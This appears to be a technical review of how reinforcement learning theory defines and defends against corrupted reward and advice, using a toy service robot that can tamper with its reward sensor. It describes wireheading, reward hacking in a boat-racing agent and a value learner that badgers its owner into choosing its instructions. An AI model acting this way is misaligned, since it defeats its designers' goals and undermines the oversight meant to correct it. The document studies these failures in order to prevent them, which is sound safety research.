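# Corruption of reward and advice in delegated learning: the formal definitions and what they capture

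## Reward, advisors and what can go wrong with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers choose the reward so that a high total goes with the behaviour they want. But the agent has no direct access to what they want, only to a number from a sensor, a scoring program or a person. Any of these sources can be wrong, or can become wrong because of something the agent did. The *true reward* is the reward the designers intend the agent to earn, and the *observed reward* is the signal it receives.

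*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. From then on, its observed reward is at the maximum while its true reward is zero. The paper also cites a real agent, which Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent scored well by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

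Some designs add an *advisor*, a person or policy that the agent can ask to choose an action for it. An advisor can help the agent avoid mistakes that the reward signal would reveal too late, but the advisor can fail too, just as the reward signal can. Formal definitions of these failures differ in what the agent can know and whom it can trust, though most start from the same few notions.

### Decision processes, value and regret

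A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of an agent acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these chances don't depend on anything earlier in the history. The reward function assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness and may depend on everything the agent has seen so far.

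To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time. The *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, is the weight of the next step relative to this one, so a reward n steps away counts γⁿ. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), which is why that number serves as the *horizon* t, roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the sum by 1−γ, which turns it into a weighted average reward per step:

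V(s) = (1−γ) · max over policies of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

Q(s, a) = (1−γ) · R(s) + γ · E[V(next state)]

V(s), the *value* of a state s, is the most reward an agent can expect from that state onward. Q(s, a), the *Q-value*, is the most reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-values needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

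*Regret* is the value lost compared with the best policy for the true environment. Everitt and colleagues measure it in true reward. This choice matters because an agent can have zero regret in observed reward while failing completely at its task.

### The running example

A service robot has three states and three actions, *serve*, *idle* and *tamper*. It starts in Served.

| State | True reward | Observed reward | Where the actions lead | What the advisor does |
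|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 0.8 | 0.8 | serve → Served, idle → Idle, tamper → Tampered | picks serve or idle, probability 1/2 each; never tampers |
| Idle | 0.2 | 0.2 | the same | the same |
| Tampered | 0 | 1 | every action → Tampered | approves of everything |

Tampered is a *corrupt state*, one in which the observed reward, the advisor or both stop being reliable. Here both do.

With γ = 0.99, the Q-values in Served depend on which reward one feeds into the formula:

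| Action in Served | Q-value, true reward | Q-value, observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| serve | 0.800 | 0.996 |
| idle | 0.794 | 0.990 |
| tamper | 0.008 | 0.998 |

The observed Q-value for serving is as high as 0.996 because a Q-value assumes the best behaviour afterwards, and the best behaviour after serving once, judged by observed reward, is to tamper. The value for tampering at once is only 0.002 higher, but a maximiser picks the higher value however small the gap.

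So a maximiser of observed reward tampers on its first move. Its true value is 0.008, all from the opening step in Served, against 0.8 for an agent that keeps serving. Each step in Tampered loses 0.8, for a total of about 79 units of discounted reward over the horizon. As γ increases and the agent becomes more patient, the observed value of tampering at once, 0.8 + 0.2γ, and the normalised regret, 0.8γ, both rise.

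Leaving everything to the advisor is safe but mediocre. After the first step, the robot earns 0.5 a step on average, so it keeps losing 0.3 a step relative to 0.8. A good method would have to get close to 0.8 without the robot ever trying *tamper* itself. The example leaves open what the robot knows at the start because the definitions differ on this.

### Why exploration does not settle the matter

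Tampered is also a *trap*, a state from which lost long-term value cannot be recovered. In Kosoy's terms, entering a trap makes total regret grow in proportion to the horizon. We can test for a trap by computing Q-values from true reward as γ approaches 1. In Served, the Q-value of tamper tends to 0, while those of serve and idle both tend to 0.8, because one wasted step among very many has almost no effect on long-term value. Idling is therefore a mistake the agent can recover from.

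An agent that does not know its environment usually explores, commonly by acting at random with a small probability ε on each step. If the robot does this with ε = 0.05, it chooses *tamper* by chance about once in 60 steps, and its chance of going 1,000 steps without doing so is about one in 20 million. Kosoy argues more generally that algorithms that achieve sublinear regret for sufficiently broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

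Theorists have mostly avoided this problem in one of two ways. They assume that no traps exist, or they divide time into episodes and either reset the state after each one or stop counting the damage from earlier episodes. Kosoy objects that neither approach works for a spaceship or surgery, at least when no simulation is good enough to practise in.

Even if the robot lost nothing by visiting Tampered, it still would not learn that anything was wrong. Everitt and colleagues say this is because every state in ordinary reinforcement learning is "self-observing", meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reading there is false, nothing the agent sees contradicts it.

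Suppose a second world matches the running example, except that the reading of 1 in Tampered is accurate, so the true reward there is 1. Each sequence of states and observed rewards has the same probability in both worlds. Observations therefore can't change the probability p that a robot initially gives the second world, even after a thousand steps in Tampered. If the robot aims to maximize true reward over a long horizon, it should tamper when p is above 0.8 and serve when p is below 0.8.

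Repeated measurement can correct for noise in a sensor that is right on average, but not for corruption like that in the shower robot's sensor, which gives the same wrong reading each time.

### Hypotheses and delegation

The number p is a simple case of a *Bayesian prior*, which assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis. A *hypothesis* is one possible description of the environment, including which states are corrupt and how the advisor behaves. After each observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Kosoy's main theorem starts with N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N and each describing both the transitions and the advisor.

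A set of hypotheses is *learnable* when a single family of policies has (normalised) regret tending to zero on each of them as the horizon grows. Traps can make even a set of two hypotheses unlearnable. In Kosoy's example, under the first hypothesis, action a keeps the agent in a state with reward 1 per step and action b moves it permanently to a state with reward 0. The second hypothesis swaps the two actions. If the agent first picks a with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability 1−q under the first hypothesis and q under the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, and the agent can't leave the trap, so its regret can't tend to zero under both hypotheses.

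The missing information has to come from outside. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the relevant knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. One way is to write it all down as a formal specification. Another is *delegation*, in which the agent lets the advisor choose the action at one time step and sees what it chose. The action affects the environment just as if the agent had taken it. If the agent can count on the advisor never to enter a trap, one delegation is enough in the two-action example, because the action the advisor takes must be the harmless one.

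Kosoy takes this setting from Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996, usually cited by later authors as 1997), which called it "ask for help". Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. One spread the requests evenly over the training period, and the other triggered a request when the Q-values of the available actions were too close for the learner to have a clear favourite. The second rule detects indecision rather than danger, so a learner that is confidently wrong about a fatal action does not ask. The rule also triggers needless requests in mazes, where nearly every action has a similar Q-value because the learner can always double back. Clouse also found that too much advice could hinder a learner. Kosoy's *delegative learning* keeps the set-up, but the learner asks because of the risk of a trap.

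### Three things that can be corrupted

Before 2017, the literature dealt mostly with corruption of the reward signal, called *wireheading*. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models it formally by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box is a function from observations to observations, which the agent writes as part of its action at every step. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

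Ring and Orseau then ask which kinds of agent would use the box. Their reinforcement learner uses it to set its reward to 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without it. Using the box is worth more than P, and leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1−P), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2−r̄), if not sooner. For a robot that earns an average reward of 0.8 by honest service, the threshold is about 0.83. An agent with a fixed goal defined over its observations also uses the box, to produce observations that count as success, and an agent that wants to predict its inputs uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone in the long run, because data it wrote itself cannot rule out any hypothesis about the world behind the box.

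Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general intelligence. This seems too strong, since such an agent avoids the box because it has no task beyond learning, and its designers presumably had a task in mind. Ring and Orseau also present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly sure the box is there. Their core observation about the reward maximiser does not depend on much of this. The reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable reinforcement learner.

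The delusion box is not a trap, because the agent could reset it at any step, although it has no reason to. Corruption and irreversibility are separate problems, and the running example is designed to include both.

The advisor can be corrupted even when the reward sensor works perfectly. A supervisor can be deceived, worn down or pressed into approving. The advisor can also cause corruption by steering the agent into a corrupt state. *New paper* (2019), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Kosoy's work, lists both dangers. According to the notice, delegative learning under certain assumptions keeps the agent's reward and advice channels free of tampering, including tampering that the advisor would cause.

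The third thing open to corruption is the agent's own estimate of what its designers want. It matters for agents that treat reward, advice or other evidence as clues to a goal they do not yet know. Daniel Dewey proposed such *value learners* in 2011 as an alternative to reward maximisers. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, a value learner keeps a probability distribution over utility functions (candidate scorings of how things might turn out) and rates an action by

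Σ over futures h of P(h | action) · Σ over utility functions U of P(U | h) · U(h)

The weak point is P(U | h), the probability that U is the right utility function given everything that will have happened by the end of h. The same account gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich and can fly either to their home or to their workplace. Suppose home is closer, and the drone can badger its owner into saying "home". If its updating rule treats the badgered answer like any other, the drone scores well by badgering. The sensor works correctly and the owner did say "home", but the drone has picked its own instructions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agent have this problem and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

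An estimate can also be wrong without any steering. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent systematically misreads a supervisor's action in a certain state as a wish to stay there, so it rates the state far too highly.

These failures can overlap. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses the reward signal only as evidence about a utility function, with a constraint on its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. For such an agent, a corrupted signal also corrupts the estimate of the utility function. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) sorts the sources of misalignment by whether the reward comes from a function programmed in advance, a human who hands it out, or a model learned through interaction. It also allows for states that alter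 the agent's policy directly, so the agent's own code can be damaged too. The *corrupt reward MDP* of Everitt and colleagues instead combines sensor faults, wireheading and misread supervisors into a single function attached to the states.

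## Corrupt reward as a property of states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* adds one component to an ordinary MDP. In a *corrupt reward MDP*, the reward function R gives the true reward, and a *corruption function* c turns the true reward in each state into the observed one:

observed reward in s = c(s, R(s))

In the running example, c returns the true reward unchanged in Served and Idle. In Tampered it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

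Four cases motivated the definition. In the boat race, c raises the score on the loop in the lagoon, and for the house robot it returns 1 in the shower. In the third case, an intelligent agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward, so c returns a value far from the true reward in every state after the takeover. In the fourth, an agent misreads its supervisor. This agent gets its evidence from someone's actions rather than from a reward sensor, so covering it requires an extension of the definition, given below.

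In this model, the error depends on the agent's state. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) instead uses a "perturbed reward MDP", in which the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward. That suits a noisy sensor, but it can't describe a house where two rooms have a true reward of 0 and the reading is correct in one and maximal in the other, since both rooms would have the same distribution of observed reward.

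The agent knows only that it is in one of a class of possible corrupt reward MDPs. Its *worst-case regret* is its largest regret, in true reward over T steps, across that class. A policy with low worst-case regret therefore has low regret in every MDP in the class, however probable each one is.

The definition also assumes that the corruption function never changes and that the agent always knows what state it is in. Either assumption may fail in practice. Everitt and colleagues list both cases as open problems, and mention the delusion box as an example where the agent's actions change the corruption. Including the effects of an action in the state, as the running example does with Tampered, often gets around the first restriction, but it has a drawback.

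### The no-free-lunch theorem

Take again the second world, where the reading of 1 in Tampered is accurate. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it tampers with the same probability in both. Let p now stand for that probability, and suppose the robot serves forever if it doesn't tamper. Over a long run it loses

- 0.8p per step if Tampered truly pays 0
- 0.2(1−p) per step if Tampered truly pays 1

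Raising p increases one loss and decreases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.2. The robot can therefore guarantee a loss of at most 0.16 per step, and no policy has a lower worst-case loss. This bound stays the same if the true reward in Tampered can be anything between 0 and 1, because the two extremes are the worst cases.

The general theorem is much bleaker. If the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

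The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Replace every true reward r by 1−r, and adjust the corruption function so that all the readings stay as they were. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both, and if it earns g per step in one it earns 1−g in the other. Let M and m be what the best and worst policies earn in the original. The best policy in the mirror world then earns 1−m. The agent's two regrets are

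M − g in the original, and (1−m) − (1−g) = g − m in the mirror

They add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

In the mirror of the running example, Served truly pays 0.2, Idle pays 0.8 and Tampered pays 1, so the reading in Tampered is the only accurate one. Here M = 0.8 and m = 0, and the robot must lose at least 0.4 per step in one of the two worlds. If every reward function is possible, then in some world Served truly pays 1 and Tampered 0, and the bound rises to 0.5. (The exact figure for this robot is 2/3. With nothing to go on, it does best to pick one of the three states at random and stay there, and the reward may be in one of the other two.)

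The robot could guarantee 0.16 earlier because the two worlds in the miniature are not mirror images. Serving earns 0.8 in both, which is only 0.2 less than the best choice in the world where serving is wrong. The guarantee depends on knowing that the readings in Served and Idle are accurate, and the robot cannot know this when the class contains every corruption function.

Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true reward. They take the theorem as a reason to specify what that connection is supposed to be.

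### Simplifying assumptions, and two agents that fail anyway

Everitt and colleagues' main assumption is *limited reward corruption*. The designers guarantee that a set of "safe" states, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, are not corrupt, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The two-world miniature satisfies this assumption, with Served and Idle as the safe states and q = 1. Everitt and colleagues reject the alternative assumption that the reading is never off by more than some small ε, because all four of their motivating cases violate it.

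To make their negative result stronger, they also assume that the environment is easy:

1. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
2. Every state has an action that keeps the agent there.
3. High rewards are common among the risky states. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of these states has a true reward below δ, so at least half of them pay 0.5 or more.

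The paper concedes that the second condition typically fails outside toy problems. The running example meets only the second condition. Tampered is a trap, which breaks the first condition, and its true reward of 0 breaks the third.

The Bayesian *RL agent* maximises expected observed reward, while the Bayesian *CR agent* (for "corrupt reward") maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. For some classes that satisfy all these assumptions with q = 2, both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states, so ten risky states give a regret of 0.9 per step.

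Suppose the ten states have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent can move to any state. The RL agent explores and then settles in the state with a reading of 1.0. But there is another world with the same readings, in which that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with a reading of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The assumptions allow this world because only two of its states are corrupt. The CR agent may distrust the reading of 1.0 and settle in, for example, the state with a reading of 0.9, but there is a third world in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with a reading of 0.1 has a true reward of 0.9. Wherever the agent settles, the class contains a world in which it has picked the worst state.

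This result concerns what can be guaranteed. By definition, the CR agent still does as well as possible on average under its own prior, and if that prior gives little weight to the unlucky world, that world has little effect on the agent's expected performance. The theorem shows that treating reward as evidence is not enough to make an agent safe. If nothing the agent observes bears on which states are corrupt, its safety depends on its prior.

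### Quantilisation

The miniature suggests randomising as a possible remedy. A CR agent there either tampers or doesn't, depending on its prior. In the worst case, it loses 0.8 per step if it tampers and 0.2 if it doesn't. A robot that tampers with probability 0.2 can guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.16 per step. Randomising helps because no single world is the worst for both tampering and not tampering.

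Everitt and colleagues take the idea of a *quantilising agent* from Jessica Taylor (2016). The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

Its regret bound takes only a few lines. Let |S| be the number of states. Since high rewards are common, at least (1−δ)|S| states pass the threshold, and at most q of those are corrupt. At worst the corrupt ones truly pay 0 and the others pay δ, so the agent earns at least

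δ · (1 − q / ((1−δ)|S|))

per step. This is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. If one in ten is, it is already 0.53.

Other kinds of randomness don't work as well. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just under 1, and very many actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent randomises over states, so it is equally likely to end up in either.

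Everitt and colleagues tested this in a gridworld of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The baselines were Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from experience, and a "softmax" version that is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. The table gives average observed reward, then average true reward.

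| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.009 | 0.92 / 0.031 | 0.92 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.035 | 0.67 / 0.074 | 0.66 / 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.378 | 0.93 / 0.594 | 0.92 / 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.133 | 0.93 / 0.621 | 0.93 / 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.049 | 0.94 / 0.504 | 0.92 / 0.765 |

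The Q-learning agent spends almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents have similar observed rewards but far more true reward in most settings. Their results vary widely between runs because they depend on which tile the agent happened to draw.

The one-goal column looks odd. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should all select the same tiles, namely the goals and the corrupt one. Choosing uniformly at random among these tiles would give an average true reward of about 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to this, but those for one goal fall short, and δ = 0.8, the value the formula recommends for one corrupt tile in 25, yields only 0.049. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The formal bound is no help here, because most tiles give a reward of 0.1, so high rewards are uncommon.

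In the running example, the quantilising robot fails because its random walk takes it into Tampered, which has no exit, before it gets to choose. If we add an exit, the robot draws Served or Tampered with equal probability (for 0.2 < δ ≤ 0.8) and loses 0.4 per step on average, more than the 0.3 it would lose by leaving everything to the advisor.

In most realistic tasks, an agent can't stay in one good state, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general version that picks among policies. These policies must earn their reward in different states, because otherwise most of the candidates could be different routes to the same corrupt state. The resulting bound, 1 − δ(1 − q/k), has the same form, where k is the number of states that support the chosen policies. The bound is weak whenever the agent spends much of its time travelling, and Everitt and colleagues call the agent unsuitable for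 practical use.

A more basic worry is that the bounds depend on the number of corrupt states, which depends on how the state space is defined. Suppose a robot moves among 1,000 situations and can reach a switch that disables its sensor until it flips the switch back. Since corruption has to be a property of states, each state must record the switch's position. This gives 2,000 states, 1,000 of them corrupt, and a regret bound of 0.91. Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading may need a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case a random choice would be unlikely to produce it. But if the effects last, a single such sequence can make half the states in the state space reachable.

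### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only evidence about a corrupt state's reward comes from that state itself. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state s instead observes a randomly drawn state s′ and a reading of the reward of s′ as it appears from s. The reading may be blank if s offers no information about s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every reading is blank except the one for the current state.

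The assumption of limited corruption carries over. Readings taken from a safe state are correct whatever state they concern, and at most q of the risky states give false ones. The learnability theorem then requires, for every state s′, that the agent can observe its reward either

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states.

If this holds and the agent can get from any state to any other, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps. An observation from a safe state gives the true reward directly. Without a safe state, the agent uses the reward value that most viewpoints agree on, since the q corrupt viewpoints are too few to form a majority. With q = 1, three viewpoints are enough.

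With decoupled feedback, the CR agent therefore has vanishing average regret, a guarantee it lacked without such feedback. A policy could explore until it knows the true reward function and then run a standard learning algorithm. Such a policy has sublinear regret in every world of the class. The CR agent minimises expected regret under its prior, so it can't do worse than that policy in the long run.

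The learning time is finite but may be long. The proof bounds it by 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected number of steps needed to get between the two most distant states. For a 5×5 grid with five actions and D = 8, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. It assumes the agent explores by random walk, and an agent that explored more sensibly would need far fewer steps.

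Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare several ways of teaching values. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. The condition on safe states is plausible here because the person can do this while the agent is in the lab. Learning values from stories can satisfy the majority condition, because an agent can hear a story about almost any state from almost anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the true reward by watching a person act, is a borderline case because the person's action mostly gives information about states within easy reach.

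Researchers had disagreed about that last method. Some held that such an agent has no reason to corrupt its evidence, since its only goal is to learn what the person prefers. Others replied that it observes a function of the true reward, as an ordinary agent does, and is just as exposed to corruption. A small example favours the second view. There are two states, and in state 2 the agent always perceives the person making the move that favours staying there. Either the person prefers state 2, or the person prefers state 1 and the agent's perception is faulty in state 2. The example sets the transition probabilities so that both hypotheses predict a 50% chance of moving to state 1 afterwards, and no amount of experience can distinguish them. An agent that considers faulty perception less likely stays in state 2 forever, with no information from state 1 about which hypothesis is true. If it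 is wrong, its regret is as high as it can be, even though its only goal was to learn what the person prefers.

All of this concerns faults that depend on where the agent is. A person who misjudges a state will misjudge it wherever the agent asks from, so a majority vote will repeat the error. Everitt and colleagues say such cases probably need different assumptions. Decoupled approval, a later, related idea, separates the action a supervisor judges from the action the agent takes.

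Decoupled feedback solves much of the service robot's problem. If Served is safe and someone there can tell the robot that Tampered is worth 0, the robot doesn't need to visit Tampered to find out. The theorem still doesn't cover the robot, because Tampered is a trap and the exploring policy in the proof enters it. Reward information also doesn't tell the robot which action leads to Tampered, so it must either try the actions or learn from an advisor who already knows.

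### Spiky corruption

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, try to detect corrupt states without a second viewpoint. They assume that the true reward changes gradually from state to state, so a corrupt state stands out from nearby states.

To make this precise, the designers supply a distance d between states, and true rewards must satisfy

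|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y

Two states violate this condition when their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. A state's score can be either the number of its violations or their total size. The printed formula for the total size has a minimum where it should have a maximum. The corruption is *spiky* if at least one state is honest and every corrupt state scores higher than every honest state. For this comparison, a corrupt state's score counts only its violations with honest states, while an honest state's score counts its violations with all states.

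The detection algorithm follows from the definition. It sorts the states by score, highest first, and checks each one in turn for violations against the states it hasn't yet marked. If it finds any, it marks the state as corrupt and moves on. Otherwise it stops. The corrupt states come first because their scores are higher, and no violations remain once they are all marked, so the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states.

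Mancuso and colleagues replace each false reading with the lowest value the true reward could have, given the honest states and the distances. They prove that if some optimal policy never visits a corrupt state, an agent that learns from these substitute rewards will be optimal. They admit that this condition is very strong, especially where transitions are random.

The experiments used two 5×5 grids. True rewards ranged from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, and a few corrupt tiles showed a reward of 11 when their true reward was 6. A standard learning algorithm went to the corrupt tiles and collected 48 units of true reward per episode, while its observed reward was 73. With detection added, it collected 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes (57,000 against 31,410 on one grid, and 94,380 against 45,310 on the other). The method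 worked on the second grid even though the optimal route there has to cross corrupt tiles, which violates the condition of the optimality theorem.

The running example, however, is not spiky under any distance. The true rewards of Served and Tampered differ by 0.8, so the distance between them must be at least 0.8, and their readings of 0.8 and 1 differ by much less than that. Only Idle and Tampered, with readings of 0.2 and 1, can have readings that differ by more than their distance. Such a violation counts equally against both states, so Idle looks as suspicious as Tampered. Another honest state of low value would break the tie. If the robot also had a charging state with a true reward of 0.1, and distances equal to the differences in true reward, Tampered would have two violations while Idle and charging had one each.

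To set the distances d, the designers must already know how far apart the true rewards of any two states can be. If they make the distances large to be safe, they hide the corruption. A fault that inflates the readings smoothly across a whole region also cannot be detected, except perhaps at the region's edges.

### Corruption budgets

Most current theory on corruption-robust learning measures how much corruption there is rather than where it occurs. An adversary can falsify rewards, and sometimes transitions, up to a total budget C, and the aim is an algorithm whose regret grows slowly with C.

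The measure comes from work on bandits, which are learning problems with one state and several actions. The first bound, from 2018, multiplied the ordinary regret (the reward lost while learning) by C. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) recounts that a sharper analysis the next year made C an added term instead. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the measure to problems with many states. In that setting, the agent acts for T steps, divided into episodes of H steps, and returns to a starting state at the beginning of each episode. Most episodes follow one fixed MDP. Before any episode, the adversary may look at the agent's policy and substitute a different MDP, and C is the number of episodes in which it does so. The agent never learns which episodes were corrupted or how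 many.

Standard algorithms are fragile because they rely on the early episodes for exploration, and an adversary can use its whole budget on those episodes. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side. Learner number ℓ receives each episode's data with a probability of about 1 in 2^ℓ, so once 2^ℓ reaches C, the number of corrupted episodes, a learner's data contains at most about one corrupted episode in expectation. These more robust learners restrict which actions the less robust ones may choose. The leading term of the regret is about (C+1)√(SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of H.

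Later bounds are tighter. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) summarises the best as growing like √K + C over K episodes, with a matching lower bound. For linear bandits, where the reward depends linearly on d features of the action, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives a bound that grows like d√T + dC when the algorithm knows C.

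*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that the term in C cannot be removed for a broad family of bandits. The adversary in the proof uses one unit of its budget C each time it replaces a true reward of 1. If this happens with a small probability p at each step, the budget lasts for about C/p steps, and the learner loses nearly half a unit on each.

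These results are strong when corruption is temporary. Suppose the bound is √T + C, ignoring constants, and the agent runs for a million steps. If the adversary's budget is 100 units, the agent loses at most 1,100, or about a thousandth of a unit per step. But if the service robot spends those steps in Tampered, where each reading is off by 1, C is about a million and the bound is 1,001,000. The robot can't lose more than 800,000 whatever it does, so the bound rules nothing out. Even one fixed fault in one state, about the simplest corruption function there is, eventually exceeds any budget that doesn't grow with time. Schlisselberg and colleagues likewise note that in their field a large deviation at a single state makes the regret bound grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

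The corruption budget C depends on which false readings count. Under the definition in Lykouris and colleagues, the sensor in Tampered makes every episode count as corrupted, so C = K even for a robot that never tampers. If we instead count only the false readings that the robot sees, C is zero for a robot that keeps serving. But C is then small only because the robot already avoids Tampered, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

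The two worlds of the miniature show that better proofs won't help. Suppose the robot starts each day in Served, so that Tampered is no longer a permanent trap. In the world where the true reward in Tampered is 1, nothing is corrupt and C = 0. An algorithm that guarantees regret of √T + C without knowing C must lose very little in that world, so it has to tamper almost all the time. It can't tell the worlds apart, so it also tampers almost all the time in the world where the true reward in Tampered is 0, and loses nearly 0.8 per step. The bound allows this loss because C is very large there.

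*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret bound of the form U + √(UC) plus a smaller term. U grows only with the square of log T, so the bound stays well below T even when C = T. By the argument just given, no such bound can hold for true reward when the corruption is permanent. It can hold only if regret counts the rewards as delivered, including false ones, and by that measure a robot in Tampered does very well.

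Schlisselberg and colleagues drop the budget and let transitions be arbitrarily bad at a fixed set of steps in each episode. Their learner's regret grows with √K however extreme the deviations are, though it grows exponentially with the number of bad steps. But the learner is evaluated on the same losses it observes, so the model doesn't include false readings.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, separate true from observed reward and let corruption grow with time. On each step an attacker replaces the reward with probability ε. They train a transformer against a population of attackers that learn alongside it. In bandit problems the transformer earns more true reward than algorithms designed to be robust, but they prove no bound. A learner in this setting can exploit the share 1−ε of the readings for every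 action that remains correct, whereas in Tampered that share is zero.

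## Delegating when only the advisor sees the reward

Exploring would take the service robot into Tampered, but an advisor who already knows where the actions lead could make that exploration unnecessary. In the 2017 essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy proves that a sufficiently rational advisor is enough even if the agent never sees a reward. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, while the agent knows neither and has to infer the reward from what the advisor does when asked. This makes the setting a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

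An agent that receives no reward signal has no reward sensor to short-circuit. In the running example, the observed-reward column disappears, so the robot no longer has a reason to seek a reading of 1. But the advice can still be corrupted. Kosoy's examples are sabotage of the channel between the operator and the agent, manipulation of the operator, and replacement of the operator.

### Delegation and learning

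The setting is more general than an MDP, and no situation ever has to repeat. An *interface* consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action, and the reward function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1.

The agent delegates by taking an extra action, ⊥, and its next observation then includes the advisor's choice. A hypothesis therefore consists of an environment, a reward function and an advisor policy. If two hypotheses have the same environment but different reward functions, the agent can tell them apart only if the advisor would behave differently under each.

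Learnability has the same meaning as before. It requires a family of policies, one for each t, which Kosoy calls a *metapolicy*. The agent may therefore behave differently when it has a longer period to plan for.

This freedom matters even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Suppose an agent earns nothing while it studies, and after n steps of study it can earn 1 − 1/n per step forever. A fixed policy that studies for 100 steps then earns 0.01 less than the limit of 1 on every step, however long it runs, and one that never stops studying earns nothing. A metapolicy can study for √t steps, so for large t both the fraction of time spent studying and the shortfall per step afterwards are negligible.

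Kosoy also proves two general facts about learnability. First, if a countable set of hypotheses is learnable, then a Bayesian agent that gives each of them positive prior probability learns it. This is because the agent does at least as well on average as the metapolicy that learns the set, and a lasting loss on any one hypothesis would lower that average. Second, a countable set is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are, since the agent can switch to policies that handle more and more hypotheses as t increases. Kosoy can therefore concentrate on finite sets.

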